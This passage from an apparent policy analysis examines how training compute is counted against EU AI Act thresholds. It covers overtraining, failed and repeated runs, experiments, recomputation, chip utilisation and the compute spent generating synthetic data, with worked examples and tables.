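Since no developer has unlimited text, overtraining can't inflate a large count as easily as a small one. A 0.6-billion-parameter model would need 2.8 quadrillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Developers can repeat their text, but Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a lecture by a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, warns that about four passes already degrade an ordinary dense model. If 36 trillion tokens is the practical limit, the most overtrained model at each threshold looks like this:

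| Threshold (FLOP) | Parameters needed | Tokens per parameter | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.46 billion | 78,000 | about 100 |
| 10^25 | 46 billion | 780 | about 3.3 |
| 10^26 | 463 billion | 78 | about 1.2 |

Overtraining is therefore mainly a problem for the lower EU threshold. It is a moderate problem at 10^25 FLOP and close to irrelevant for the state laws in California and New York. Larger datasets would change this. With 100 trillion usable tokens, a model with about 17 billion parameters could reach 10^25 FLOP, and its inflation factor would be much higher.

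### How far the formula can be trusted

Both worked cases fall well outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each case uses 72 times their maximum token count, and the second model is about three times the size of their largest.

Model C's ratio of tokens to parameters requires even more extrapolation. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) puts the highest ratio in the original experiments at 341. The 46-billion-parameter model's ratio is a little over twice that, and Model C's is 176 times that.

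Kricheli and colleagues also explain why a formula can fit its own data well and still fail elsewhere. If a researcher trains every model at 20 tokens per parameter, doubling a model's size also doubles its data, and both terms in the formula shrink by a little over a fifth. The results can't show which term caused the improvement, so many different coefficients fit almost equally well. Those coefficients give different predictions when the data grows and the model doesn't, as happens in overtraining. In experiments with about 1,900 small models, fits based on varied token-to-parameter ratios predicted new results better in 97.3% of comparisons. Hoffmann and colleagues varied their ratios enough to pass the test that Kricheli and colleagues propose, so the formula rests on better data than many others, but that doesn't validate it at 60,000 tokens per parameter.

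Other plausible coefficients give different inflation factors. The unrounded originals from Hoffmann and colleagues give about 32 for Model C and 1.5 for the larger model. Sardana and colleagues fitted the formula to their own experiments, which included far more overtrained models, and got coefficients that give about 76 and 7. Neither set is better than the corrected fit. The original coefficients came from a faulty procedure. The fit by Sardana and colleagues implies an optimum of under two tokens per parameter at the larger size, although their own experiments showed that training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter is inefficient. The safe reading is that Model C's inflation factor is in the tens and the larger model's is above one and probably below ten.

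A better formula wouldn't remove the difficulty entirely, because large models have little reducible loss left. For the 46-billion-parameter model, a 0.7% error in the predicted total loss changes the equivalent compute by nearly a factor of two.

The optimal ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the optimal ratio is lower for better data. For models trained on such data, these figures understate the degree of overtraining.

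### What experiments with overtrained models show

Gadre and colleagues tested whether the loss of overtrained models is predictable. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. From a handful of small runs that together used 300 times less compute, they predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the usual optimum for its size. The prediction was within 0.7%. They also found that loss fell at the same rate with added compute, whatever the ratio of tokens to parameters. Overtrained models had a higher loss than compute-optimal ones trained with the same compute, but the gap didn't widen as compute increased.

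Loss is only a stand-in for what a model can do, so they also predicted average error on 17 tasks, such as answering questions and completing sentences. Their prediction for the overtrained model was within 3.6%. Predictions for single tasks were much worse, and one for another model was off by about 80%. A regulator could perhaps use such methods to estimate a model's general capability, but not to find out whether it has a specific dangerous ability.

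Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters, going to higher ratios of tokens to parameters. The smallest model's loss kept falling up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its average score on a broad set of tests kept rising, although some researchers had suspected that small models eventually stop improving. The larger models were tested only up to 1,000 tokens per parameter or less, and they showed no plateau either. Improvement did become very slow, however, and the usual formula overestimated the benefit of extra data at high ratios when it was fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter.

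Those experiments all measured models straight after pre-training, before they were fine-tuned into assistants. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that extra pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They took saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, from different points in its training and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on science questions, roughly the level of a version trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

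Their explanation is that longer training makes the parameters more fragile. They trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changes the parameters, and beyond some point the extra damage outweighs what the model gained from the extra text. A developer can limit the damage by changing the parameters more gently, but the model may then learn less from fine-tuning.

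It isn't clear how many commercial models this affects. Springer and colleagues saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in the smaller model began at around 2,500. If this ratio determines when the decline begins, the 46-billion-parameter model in the worked case is probably unaffected and Model C is far past that point. But nobody has shown that the ratio alone determines it, and developers who train small models on tens of trillions of tokens presumably check whether the last few trillion help.

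The last 0.7 trillion tokens of OLMo-1B's training took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP and made the fine-tuned model worse, so a higher compute count does not necessarily mean a more capable model. The European Commission's guidelines count compute that contributes to capabilities, and they specifically include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, whether or not the updates helped. These operations therefore count, even though a provider might argue that they contributed nothing to capability.

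### When a small model gets several attempts

Newer research suggests that overtraining is less wasteful than it looks. The inflation factor compares models that answer each question once, but developers increasingly let a model make many attempts at a problem. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute that a 70-billion-parameter model uses for one. If each attempt by the small model independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

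Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how a developer should train a model that will make repeated attempts at each question. They fixed the amount of compute for training and for answering, and gave smaller models proportionally more attempts. They fitted two formulas to the results of 106 models on eight fairly simple tasks. Under both formulas, the best model was much smaller and more overtrained than Chinchilla's ratio would make it. They then trained some new models in this range, which outperformed Chinchilla-optimal models given the same compute for answering. The advantage persisted after fine-tuning, even though the overtrained models were harder to fine-tune.

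All of their models had fewer than one billion parameters, so applying the results at 10^25 FLOP requires a long extrapolation. The method also counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but in practice someone has to pick out the right one. This is easy for code that can be tested but hard for medical advice. Still, when answers are easy to check, comparing single answers understates what an overtrained model can do on a limited budget, and the model's true inflation factor is lower than the loss formula suggests.

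### Mixture-of-experts models

The calculations so far have assumed dense models. According to Tramel, the leading models are now all mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Compute depends on the parameters that are active for a token, but the model can store knowledge in all of them. Such a model therefore looks much further past the compute-optimal point when its training tokens are divided by active parameters than when they are divided by total parameters.

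Tramel plotted recent open models and found that they were trained on about 614 tokens per active parameter but only 36 per total parameter. He left out the small, heavily overtrained members of mixture-of-experts families, so the figures describe the larger models. Counting active parameters puts these models at about 31 times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, with an inflation factor of about 2.7, while counting total parameters puts them at less than twice the optimal ratio, with almost no wasted compute.

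The second ratio is probably more accurate. Each sub-network in a mixture-of-experts model sees only a fraction of the training tokens, and Tramel cites research which found that the data these models need grows with their total size. But a parameter that the model uses for one token in fifteen probably contributes less than one it uses for every token. Researchers haven't settled the compute-optimal ratio, which also depends on the number of sub-networks and how many are active at once. An inflation factor from the dense formula therefore isn't good evidence that a large mixture-of-experts model is overtrained.

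Developers can also make answers from a data centre cheaper by keeping a large model and activating only a small part of it for each token, which reduces the incentive to overtrain a small one. This works less well on a phone or laptop, where all of the parameters have to fit in memory. Extreme overtraining is therefore likely to remain most common in small models for personal devices, whose training compute is close to the 10^23 threshold and far below 10^25.

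### Cheap models and risk

Low capability for a given amount of compute doesn't guarantee low risk. A small model costs little to run and works on ordinary hardware. Once its developer has published the parameters, nobody can recall them. Sardana and colleagues point out that of two equally good models, the smaller may attract more demand because it responds faster. If many people use a mediocre model, or a few people run it millions of times, it could do more harm than a better model that few can afford.

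Overtraining is even some evidence that a developer expects heavy use. If the developer is minimising lifetime compute, the formula shows how many tokens the model would have to process to justify its design:

D_inf = 3D × (α × parameter term / (β × data term) − 1)

For Model C this comes to about 1.8 quadrillion tokens, or 1.8 million for each of a billion users. But the developer may have had other reasons. Model E in the Commission's annex has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on the same 36 trillion tokens, which suggests that one company had a large dataset and trained a family of models on it. A developer may also need a model that fits on a phone, regardless of how many people use it.

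The objection is a good argument against using equivalent compute to measure risk, but a much weaker one for counting overtraining in full. If Model C's developer had stopped at 27 trillion tokens, training compute would have been 9.7 × 10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. The model would have cost the same to run and been just as easy to distribute, and by the formula its loss would have been only about 0.1% higher.

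Low running costs also matter more for some harms than for others. Spam and simple scams need volume more than skill, and plenty of models below every threshold can already write them. Helping someone build a weapon takes skill, and many cheap attempts are useful only if the model sometimes gets it right and the user can tell when it has. A regulator worried about how widely a model spreads would learn more from the number of users or downloads than from the length of training. The AI Act partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on grounds other than compute.

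## Failed runs, restarts, repeated computation and experiments

Overtraining improves the finished model a little, but developers also use compute that does not contribute to its final parameters. When chips fail, a run has to repeat its latest steps, and when training becomes unstable, the team returns to an earlier version. Researchers abandon some runs that turn out badly and do many others only to test an idea. The EU's rules exclude most of this compute from the count, but common ways of measuring compute can include some of it.

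### Work lost when hardware fails

The chips in a large training run combine their results after each step and update the parameters together, so when one chip fails, all of them have to stop. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model with 65 billion parameters, describes how a single failure forced the whole 480-chip job to restart. Hardware problems came up almost every week.

Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters and the other numbers they need to resume training. After a failure, the job returns to the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then, so the first attempt at those steps contributes nothing to the final model. K2's developers saved 360 checkpoints. If they spaced them evenly, one failure could require repeating at most about 0.3% of the run.

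Bigger clusters fail more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of pre-training. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. An earlier Meta model, OPT-175B, had over 40 interruptions in two weeks on only 992 chips, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

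A failure adds to the FLOP count only through the training steps that must be repeated, since chips sit idle while engineers look for the broken one. If failures come at random moments, each one wastes half a checkpoint interval on average. With a failure every three hours and, for illustration, a checkpoint every ten minutes, the run repeats about five minutes of work every three hours, or just under 3%. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures lowered the efficiency of the Llama 3 run by only about 1%. They also expect a cluster of 100,000 chips to have a failure roughly every 30 minutes. Ten-minute checkpoints would then waste about a sixth of the work, so the developer would have to save much more often.

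Developers have become better at limiting the computation they lose to failures. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes early jobs that lost substantial progress and that staff restarted by hand. A month later, the same organisation lost much less when it trained a 123-billion-parameter model, saving checkpoints more often and keeping the latest progress when it stopped a job. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), 97% of training time was useful over three months on 9,600 chips at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, despite more than 38,000 failures that produced an explicit error. Almost 6,000 other failures produced no explicit error. ByteDance's system detected these by monitoring for jumps in the loss or in the size of the parameter adjustments, by which time the fault had already affected the training.

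### Going back after a loss spike

The loss normally falls slowly during training, but it sometimes jumps. A hardware fault or an unlucky combination of data and parameters can cause this. The model may recover by itself. If it doesn't, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before the jump and change how training continues from there.

Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, contains the best-known account of restarts during training. The loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, the team went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur. The same batches caused no spikes when the team used them from a different checkpoint, so the data alone was not the cause. If each rollback discarded about as many steps as the team skipped batches, the team discarded 4,000 to 10,000 steps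 in total, or 2% to 4% of a run of about 255,000 steps.

A job that restarts after a hardware failure repeats the same steps and reaches the state it would have reached anyway. After a rollback, the developer continues training differently, so the discarded steps contribute only the knowledge of which data to skip.

Instability can take up a larger share of newer, less established kinds of training. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the US non-profit Allen Institute for AI, reports that the final reinforcement learning runs for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about five days, and that at least one of those days was lost to stability problems. The paper doesn't give the number of operations.

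### Runs that never become the model

The amounts are much larger when a developer abandons a whole run or never meant to release the result. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed the internal logs for Moshi, a speech model by the French laboratory Kyutai. Of 3,534 logged training runs, 1,472 failed, meaning their results were too poor to use even for choosing settings. Causes included bugs and badly chosen settings or designs. Most failed runs were small, and only four used more than one chip-year (one chip running for a year). Failed runs and debugging together used almost 14% of Kyutai's compute.

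Kyutai also ran ablations to find out which parts of its design mattered. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part, train again and compare the results. Kyutai did only 80 of these runs, but 13 used more than a chip-year each, because a comparison at a very small scale may not hold for the full model. Ablations and safety analyses took 11% of the compute, design work and the search for good settings took 71%, and the training that produced the released parameters took less than 4%.

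The share of compute spent on experiments depends heavily on how new the design is. Kyutai built its speech model, Moshi, on a text model of fairly standard design. Total compute was about 6.5 times that of the final run for the text model and about 40 times for Moshi itself.

Ai2 had more experience and a more conventional model, but *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) still found that development took 82.2% of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, or 6.85 million out of 8.34 million. These figures exclude synthetic data generation. The share was lowest in pre-training, at 68.5%, because the final pre-training runs were so large. It was above 91% in every later stage. For example, a final run of preference tuning takes little compute, but the team tried many versions before settling on one.

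Morrison and colleagues describe this as an increase from about 50% for Ai2's earlier models, but the increase was probably larger. The abstract of the earlier paper, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), puts the impact of development at about 50% of that of training, or about a third of the two combined. López-Rauhut and colleagues read the figure the same way. Each new training stage has its own settings and data choices to test, and Olmo 3 needed at least six rounds of development, compared with one for a model that only goes through pre-training.

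### Estimates for commercial developers

Leading companies don't publish logs like these, so outsiders have to work from financial figures. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. Press reports based on investor documents gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users and $1 billion for research. The last figure reflects research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed they were spread over two years, which implies research spending of $2 billion in 2024 and $5 billion for research and training together.

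It then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about April 2024 to March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of about $130 million to $1.2 billion. For the other models it started from ranges of training compute, some of them very wide, such as 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo. The central estimate for all final runs was about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion.

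The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the end of the year are projections. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, and the remaining 90% includes synthetic data generation and unreleased models as well as experiments. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on the exact numbers, because even if GPT-4.5 alone had cost $1.2 billion, that would be less than a quarter of the total.

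*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applied the same method to two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final runs were again a minority of R&D compute spending, although the MiniMax figure relies on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Without the company's video models, the MiniMax figure would be about 12%.

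| Developer or project | Unit | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues | Chip-hours | Under 4% |
| Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues | Chip-hours | 17.8% |
| OpenAI, Epoch AI | Spending | About 10% |
| Z.ai, Denain and Wu | Spending | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, Denain and Wu | Spending | 22.6% |

None of these shares is measured in FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently, because chips sit idle between runs and while people fix bugs. If final runs take 10% of the spending and experiments perform half as many operations per dollar, final runs account for about 18% of the operations. The total would then be 5.5 times the operations in the final runs, rather than the ten times that the spending share suggests.

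### What the EU text leaves open

The European Commission exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Ablations fit this description well. Researchers learn, for example, that a certain mix of data works better, then delete the test models and use that mix in the real run. A run ruined by a bug is also exempt, because it contributed nothing to the model's capabilities.

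It is harder to decide whether to count steps that a developer discards in a rollback. They didn't contribute to the final model, so the general rule excludes them. But the European Commission also tells providers to include any compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and these steps did update the parameters before the team undid the changes. The Commission's formula for estimating compute from the model's design also uses the number of passes "made during training", which, read literally, includes the discarded ones. Excluding them makes more sense, because an undone update is no longer part of the model. The choice matters little in practice, as a few percent is well within the 30% margin of error.

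Which runs count matters much more when a developer trains several complete models and releases the best. If a developer does five runs of 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, counting only the released model's run puts it far below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while counting all five gives 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

The guidelines support both counting and exempting the losing runs. Choosing a winner teaches people something, and the losing runs leave nothing in the winner's parameters, which suggests that the exemption applies. But the Commission counts discarded synthetic samples because the developer needed all of them to find the best ones, and the same reasoning applies to runs. The strongest argument for exempting the losing runs is that someone who knew the winning settings and random numbers could recreate the model with a single run. However, someone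 with the equivalent knowledge about samples could recreate only the best ten of 100, and the Commission still counts all 100.

If the developer averages the parameters of the five models instead of choosing one, all five runs clearly count. Ai2 did something similar in the middle stage of Olmo 3's training, when it ran two versions in parallel and merged them. If it had kept only the better one, the stage might have counted for half as much compute, even though it would have used the same amount.

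Read strictly, the phrase "learnt by humans" means the exemption doesn't cover a lesson that only a program has learned. Software can already search for good training settings without a person studying each result, and Morrison and colleagues expect automated research frameworks, in which language models improve training methods, to increase experimentation further. The Commission may have meant the exemption to cover any improvement that comes through knowledge rather than through parameters or data, but it hasn't said so. Experiments can use several times as much compute as the final run, so a strict reading could put a model over the threshold because its developer automated work that people used to do.

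The other accounting rules are clearer on these cases. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded branches, and its reason also applies to rollbacks and losing runs. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, which they see as contributing more to the field in general than to one model. Casper and colleagues would count all of this compute.

### How excluded work gets back into the count

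A rule can exclude an operation only if that operation can be measured separately. The formula based on a model's design separates operations automatically when the developer enters only the tokens that shaped the final parameters. The formula based on hardware starts from chip-hours, which contain no information about what the chips were doing.

Recomputation to save memory is the clearest example. As a model processes text, each layer produces intermediate results called activations, which training needs again when it works backward through the model. Many developers store only some activations and recalculate the rest, a technique called gradient checkpointing (unrelated to saved checkpoints). Recalculating all of them takes one extra forward pass, or about two more operations per parameter for each token. This raises the total from six to eight, an increase of a third, without improving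 the model.

The EU exempts recomputation, but whether its hardware formula excludes it depends on the meaning of "utilisation". Model FLOP utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed used for operations that the model's design requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation counts every operation the chip performs, including recomputation. With full recomputation, a hardware utilisation of 40% corresponds to a model utilisation of 30%. The Commission's formula uses "GPU utilisation" without specifying which, but only model utilisation is consistent with the exemption. With these figures, a provider whose model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP excluding recomputation would report 1.07 × 10^25 if it used hardware utilisation, which would put the model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

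Monitoring software adds to the confusion because it often reports the share of time a chip is busy. López-Rauhut and colleagues reasonably used a figure of 95%, based on Kyutai's observations, to estimate electricity use, but using it in the compute formula would greatly overstate the compute. Erben and colleagues put model utilisation at 20% to 60% for typical language-model training, and it can be lower still in reinforcement learning. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the model's parameters were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to generate the model's attempts.

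The middle stage of Olmo 3 32B's training shows how far the two methods can diverge. Ai2 trained the two parallel versions on 100 billion tokens each. The design formula gives:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (200 × 10^9) = 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP

The work occupied 1,024 H100 chips for about 1.5 days, or 129,600 seconds. With the peak speed and the utilisation of 50% that the Commission uses in its own example for this chip, the hardware formula gives:

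1,024 × 129,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The second result is 1.7 times the first, partly because the day and a half also includes merging the two versions and evaluating the results. The assumed utilisation is probably also too high. The two methods would agree if utilisation averaged 29% over the whole period.

If a developer calculates utilisation from the number of tokens processed, the hardware and design methods will always agree, because the hardware formula then contains the design formula. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that either estimate is right. A useful check needs an independent measurement, such as a count of operations from the chips. That measurement will include recomputation and repeated steps unless someone subtracts them.

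Erben and colleagues found an average 1.4-fold gap between the two methods, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap was probably above 2 for some models. Excluded work could explain the average gap. Full recomputation multiplies the figure by 1.33, and treating all elapsed time as useful when only 90% of it was multiplies it by another 1.11, for a combined factor of 1.48. But Erben and colleagues don't say which method usually gave the higher figure, and wrong guesses about utilisation could have the same effect. The design formula also has errors. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation that includes the extra work for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25.

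### Should experiments count?

Exempting experiments gives developers a reason to relabel real development work as experiments. Casper and colleagues see this danger in any exemption. Large experiments are also becoming easier to run. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single Microsoft site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, about 23 times a month. Under such an exemption, a developer could train a series of full-sized candidate models there and report the compute of only one.

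Counting only the final run can also misrepresent a company's effort. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole. If the extra experiments made GPT-5 better, a count of only the final run fell when it should have risen.

The argument against counting experiments is that the total would then reflect the research team more than the model. Kyutai needed 40 times the compute of the final training run to develop its speech model because nobody had built one like it. A competitor who reads the published results could skip most of that work and get a much lower count for an equally good model. Research shared between models adds to the problem. Ai2's 6.85 million hours of development, for example, served two model sizes, each with an instruction-following and a reasoning version.

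Olmo 3 also shows how a wide count could put many more models over a threshold. At 50% utilisation, the family's final runs add up to about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and including development raises the total to about 1.5 × 10^25. That would exceed the EU's upper threshold if Ai2 had to assign all of it to one model. At a more realistic 30% utilisation, the total including development would be 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold. Ai2 presents the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model as the best fully open one of its size, which is a much weaker claim than matching the world's most advanced models.

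The case for leaving out experiments is stronger if the threshold is meant to indicate capability. The scope for abuse is also limited. A developer can't label the first half of a training run an experiment and then continue from the result, because a model's total includes the earlier training of any parameters it reuses. Relabelling can hide only compute that helps through what the developer learns or selects from the experiments.

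Picking the best of several nearly identical runs improves a model much less than using the same compute for one larger run. If five runs differ only by chance and their results follow a normal distribution, the best one will on average be 1.16 standard deviations better than the mean. A single compute-optimal run with five times the compute would cut the reducible loss (the part that more parameters or data can remove) by about 25%, according to the loss formula used earlier for overtrained models. Picking the best of five would match that only if chance alone gave the runs' reducible loss a standard deviation of more than 20% of the mean. Candidates trained in different ways can differ that much, but the developer then also learns which method works better, and the exemption was written to cover that kind of benefit.

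## Generating synthetic training data

The EU's count includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, although developers can leave out most failed and exploratory runs. The model that generates the data can be many times larger than the model trained on it, and the developer may discard most of the output, so generation can take more operations than training. Nobody has enough text to take an 8-billion-parameter model past 10^25 FLOP by overtraining it, but the compute used to generate its training data can bring its total above that level.

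### From prompt to training data

A typical pipeline starts with a prompt, often with a web page or a problem attached. The generator writes one or more candidate texts, and a program or another model scores them. The developer drops low-scoring candidates and trains the new model on the rest, usually mixed with ordinary text.

Some developers have the generator rephrase existing documents, for example as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. The facts come from the source, so the task is fairly easy and the developer can keep most of the output. Others give the generator only a topic and have it write textbook chapters.

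Rejection sampling wastes more compute because the generator answers the same prompt several times and the developer keeps only the best or the correct answers. If the generator solves a problem once in 20 attempts, the developer discards 19 attempts, on average, for each correct solution.

In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts at a task serve as its training data. Attempts from an earlier version of the model soon lose their value, so the model has to keep generating new ones throughout training.

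### What a kept token costs

Generation takes only a forward pass, so each token costs about two operations per parameter instead of the six for training:

generation = 2 × G × T

training = 6 × P × D

G is the number of parameters in the generator, and T is the number of tokens it produces. P and D are the trained model's number of parameters and number of training tokens, as before. For a mixture-of-experts model, G and P include only the parameters active for each token.

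Let s be the synthetic share of the training tokens and k the share of generated tokens that the developer keeps. The generator then has to write s × D / k tokens, which gives:

generation / training = (G / P) × s / (3k)

If the generating model and the model being trained are the same size, all of the training data is synthetic and the developer keeps everything, generation takes a third as much compute as training. If the developer keeps only one token in ten, generation takes 3.3 times as much compute as training. The formula assumes that training uses each synthetic token once. With four passes through the data, the ratio of generation compute to training compute falls to a quarter of its single-pass value.

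The formula leaves out the compute used to process the generator's input and to score its output. In rephrasing, the source text is often about as long as the result, so processing it roughly doubles the compute. If the judge model is as large as the generator, scoring the candidates takes about as many operations as generating them.

### Which samples the EU counts

Paragraph 120 of the European Commission's guidelines requires a provider to count every forward pass used to generate private synthetic data. Under this rule, the provider in the earlier example counts all 100 samples even though it keeps only 10.

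A finished synthetic dataset doesn't show how many responses its developer generated and discarded. Erben and colleagues point out that one developer might keep the best of 10 responses and another the top 1% of 100, so the compute per sample varies. They give this as one reason not to count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data at all.

The Commission's rule works if the provider has good records, but it treats data a provider buys the same as data it generates. A buyer may not know how large the model that generated the data was or how much of its output the seller discarded. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a dataset made with 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use. A provider could hardly calculate the compute used to make a private dataset like this.

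The annex also has no rule for dividing the compute used to generate a dataset among the models trained on it. If a company trains models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same private dataset, the wording suggests that each model must count all of that compute, which would proportionally inflate the smallest model's count the most.

If a provider keeps one sample in a thousand from a poor batch of synthetic data, the compute used to generate the whole batch counts toward the threshold. Because failed experiments are exempt, the provider could exclude all of that compute by discarding the few samples it kept and calling the batch a failed experiment. This would hardly change the model, so a regulator would need to check whether the batch really was an experiment.

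The exemption for publicly accessible synthetic data makes sense for text that a developer finds on the web and can't tell apart from other public data. It also covers datasets that the developer generated and published itself, where it makes less sense.

### A small model above the upper threshold

Suppose a developer trains a dense 8-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Two trillion of the tokens are private synthetic data from a dense 400-billion-parameter generator, and the developer keeps one token in ten. The generator therefore writes 20 trillion tokens:

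2 × (400 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Generation takes 33 times as much compute as training and exceeds the EU's upper threshold without any help from it. The count depends heavily on what the developer does with the samples:

| Case | Generation counted (FLOP) | Total count (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten kept, all private | 1.6 × 10^25 | 1.65 × 10^25 | Yes |
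| One in five kept, all private | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | No |
| Every sample kept, all private | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | No |
| One in ten kept, an 8-billion-parameter generator | 3.2 × 10^23 | 8.0 × 10^23 | No |
| Kept samples published, discarded ones exempt | 0 | 4.8 × 10^23 | No |
| Kept samples published, discarded ones counted | 1.44 × 10^25 | 1.49 × 10^25 | Yes |

The last two rows reflect an ambiguity in the guidelines. Paragraph 120 applies when a model trains on data that isn't public, so publishing the two trillion kept tokens should exempt all of the generation compute. But the list of exemptions includes only compute used to generate public data, and the other 18 trillion tokens are never published. On the first reading, publication cuts the count by a factor of 34 without changing the model, but it also lets competitors train on the data.

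If synthetic tokens are as useful for training as web tokens, the loss formula used earlier for overtrained models gives this model an equivalent compute of about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP and an inflation factor of about 145. If the synthetic data made the model as good as one with ten times that equivalent compute, the factor would still be about 14.

This example is extreme. REWIRE, a set of rewritten web documents, contains 400 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter generator. By the same formula, generating them took an estimated 5.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 300 times less than in the example.

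### Generation in real projects

Few companies publish how much compute they use to generate data. Even Ai2 leaves it out of its unusually detailed accounts of Olmo 3. The best-known figure for a released model is an estimate for phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that generating phi-4's synthetic data with GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, used compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example because so much of its training data was synthetic. Even so, an extra 25% is less than the 30% error that the Commission allows in a compute estimate.

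Tramel calculates two further cases. For Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's collection of web text, a 12-billion-parameter model generated 1.9 trillion tokens, using about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the full 6.3 trillion tokens. His second case uses results from *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of rephrasing by Datology AI, which sells data curation. He assumes every training token was synthetic, but Datology AI used 40% synthetic data when it compared datasets. Using that figure would considerably reduce generation's share of compute.

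| Case | Generator | Generation as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| BeyondWeb, 8-billion-parameter model | 3 billion parameters | 13%, or 5% if 40% of the data is synthetic |
| BeyondWeb, 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion parameters | 33%, or 13% if 40% of the data is synthetic |
| Nemotron-CC, 8-billion-parameter model | 12 billion parameters | 15% |
| phi-4 | GPT-4o, size undisclosed | About 25% |
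| Hypothetical case above | 400 billion parameters | 3,300% |

These calculations for BeyondWeb and Nemotron-CC don't include any discarded samples, so the real shares could be higher. If Nemotron-CC had discarded half of the generator's output, its share would be 30% instead of 15%.

Chip-hours are a poor guide to generation compute. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, report that REWIRE took about 352,000 hours on H100 chips. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its training examples, the hardware formula gives 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 11 times the figure based on the generator's size. For FinePhrase, their own dataset of 486 billion tokens, the hardware formula gives 16 times the size-based figure. Some of the difference is compute the generator used to read the source documents, but most of it is probably due to low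 utilisation. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time moving data instead of calculating. A provider that applied its training utilisation to generation could overstate its compute several times over.

### What rephrasing adds

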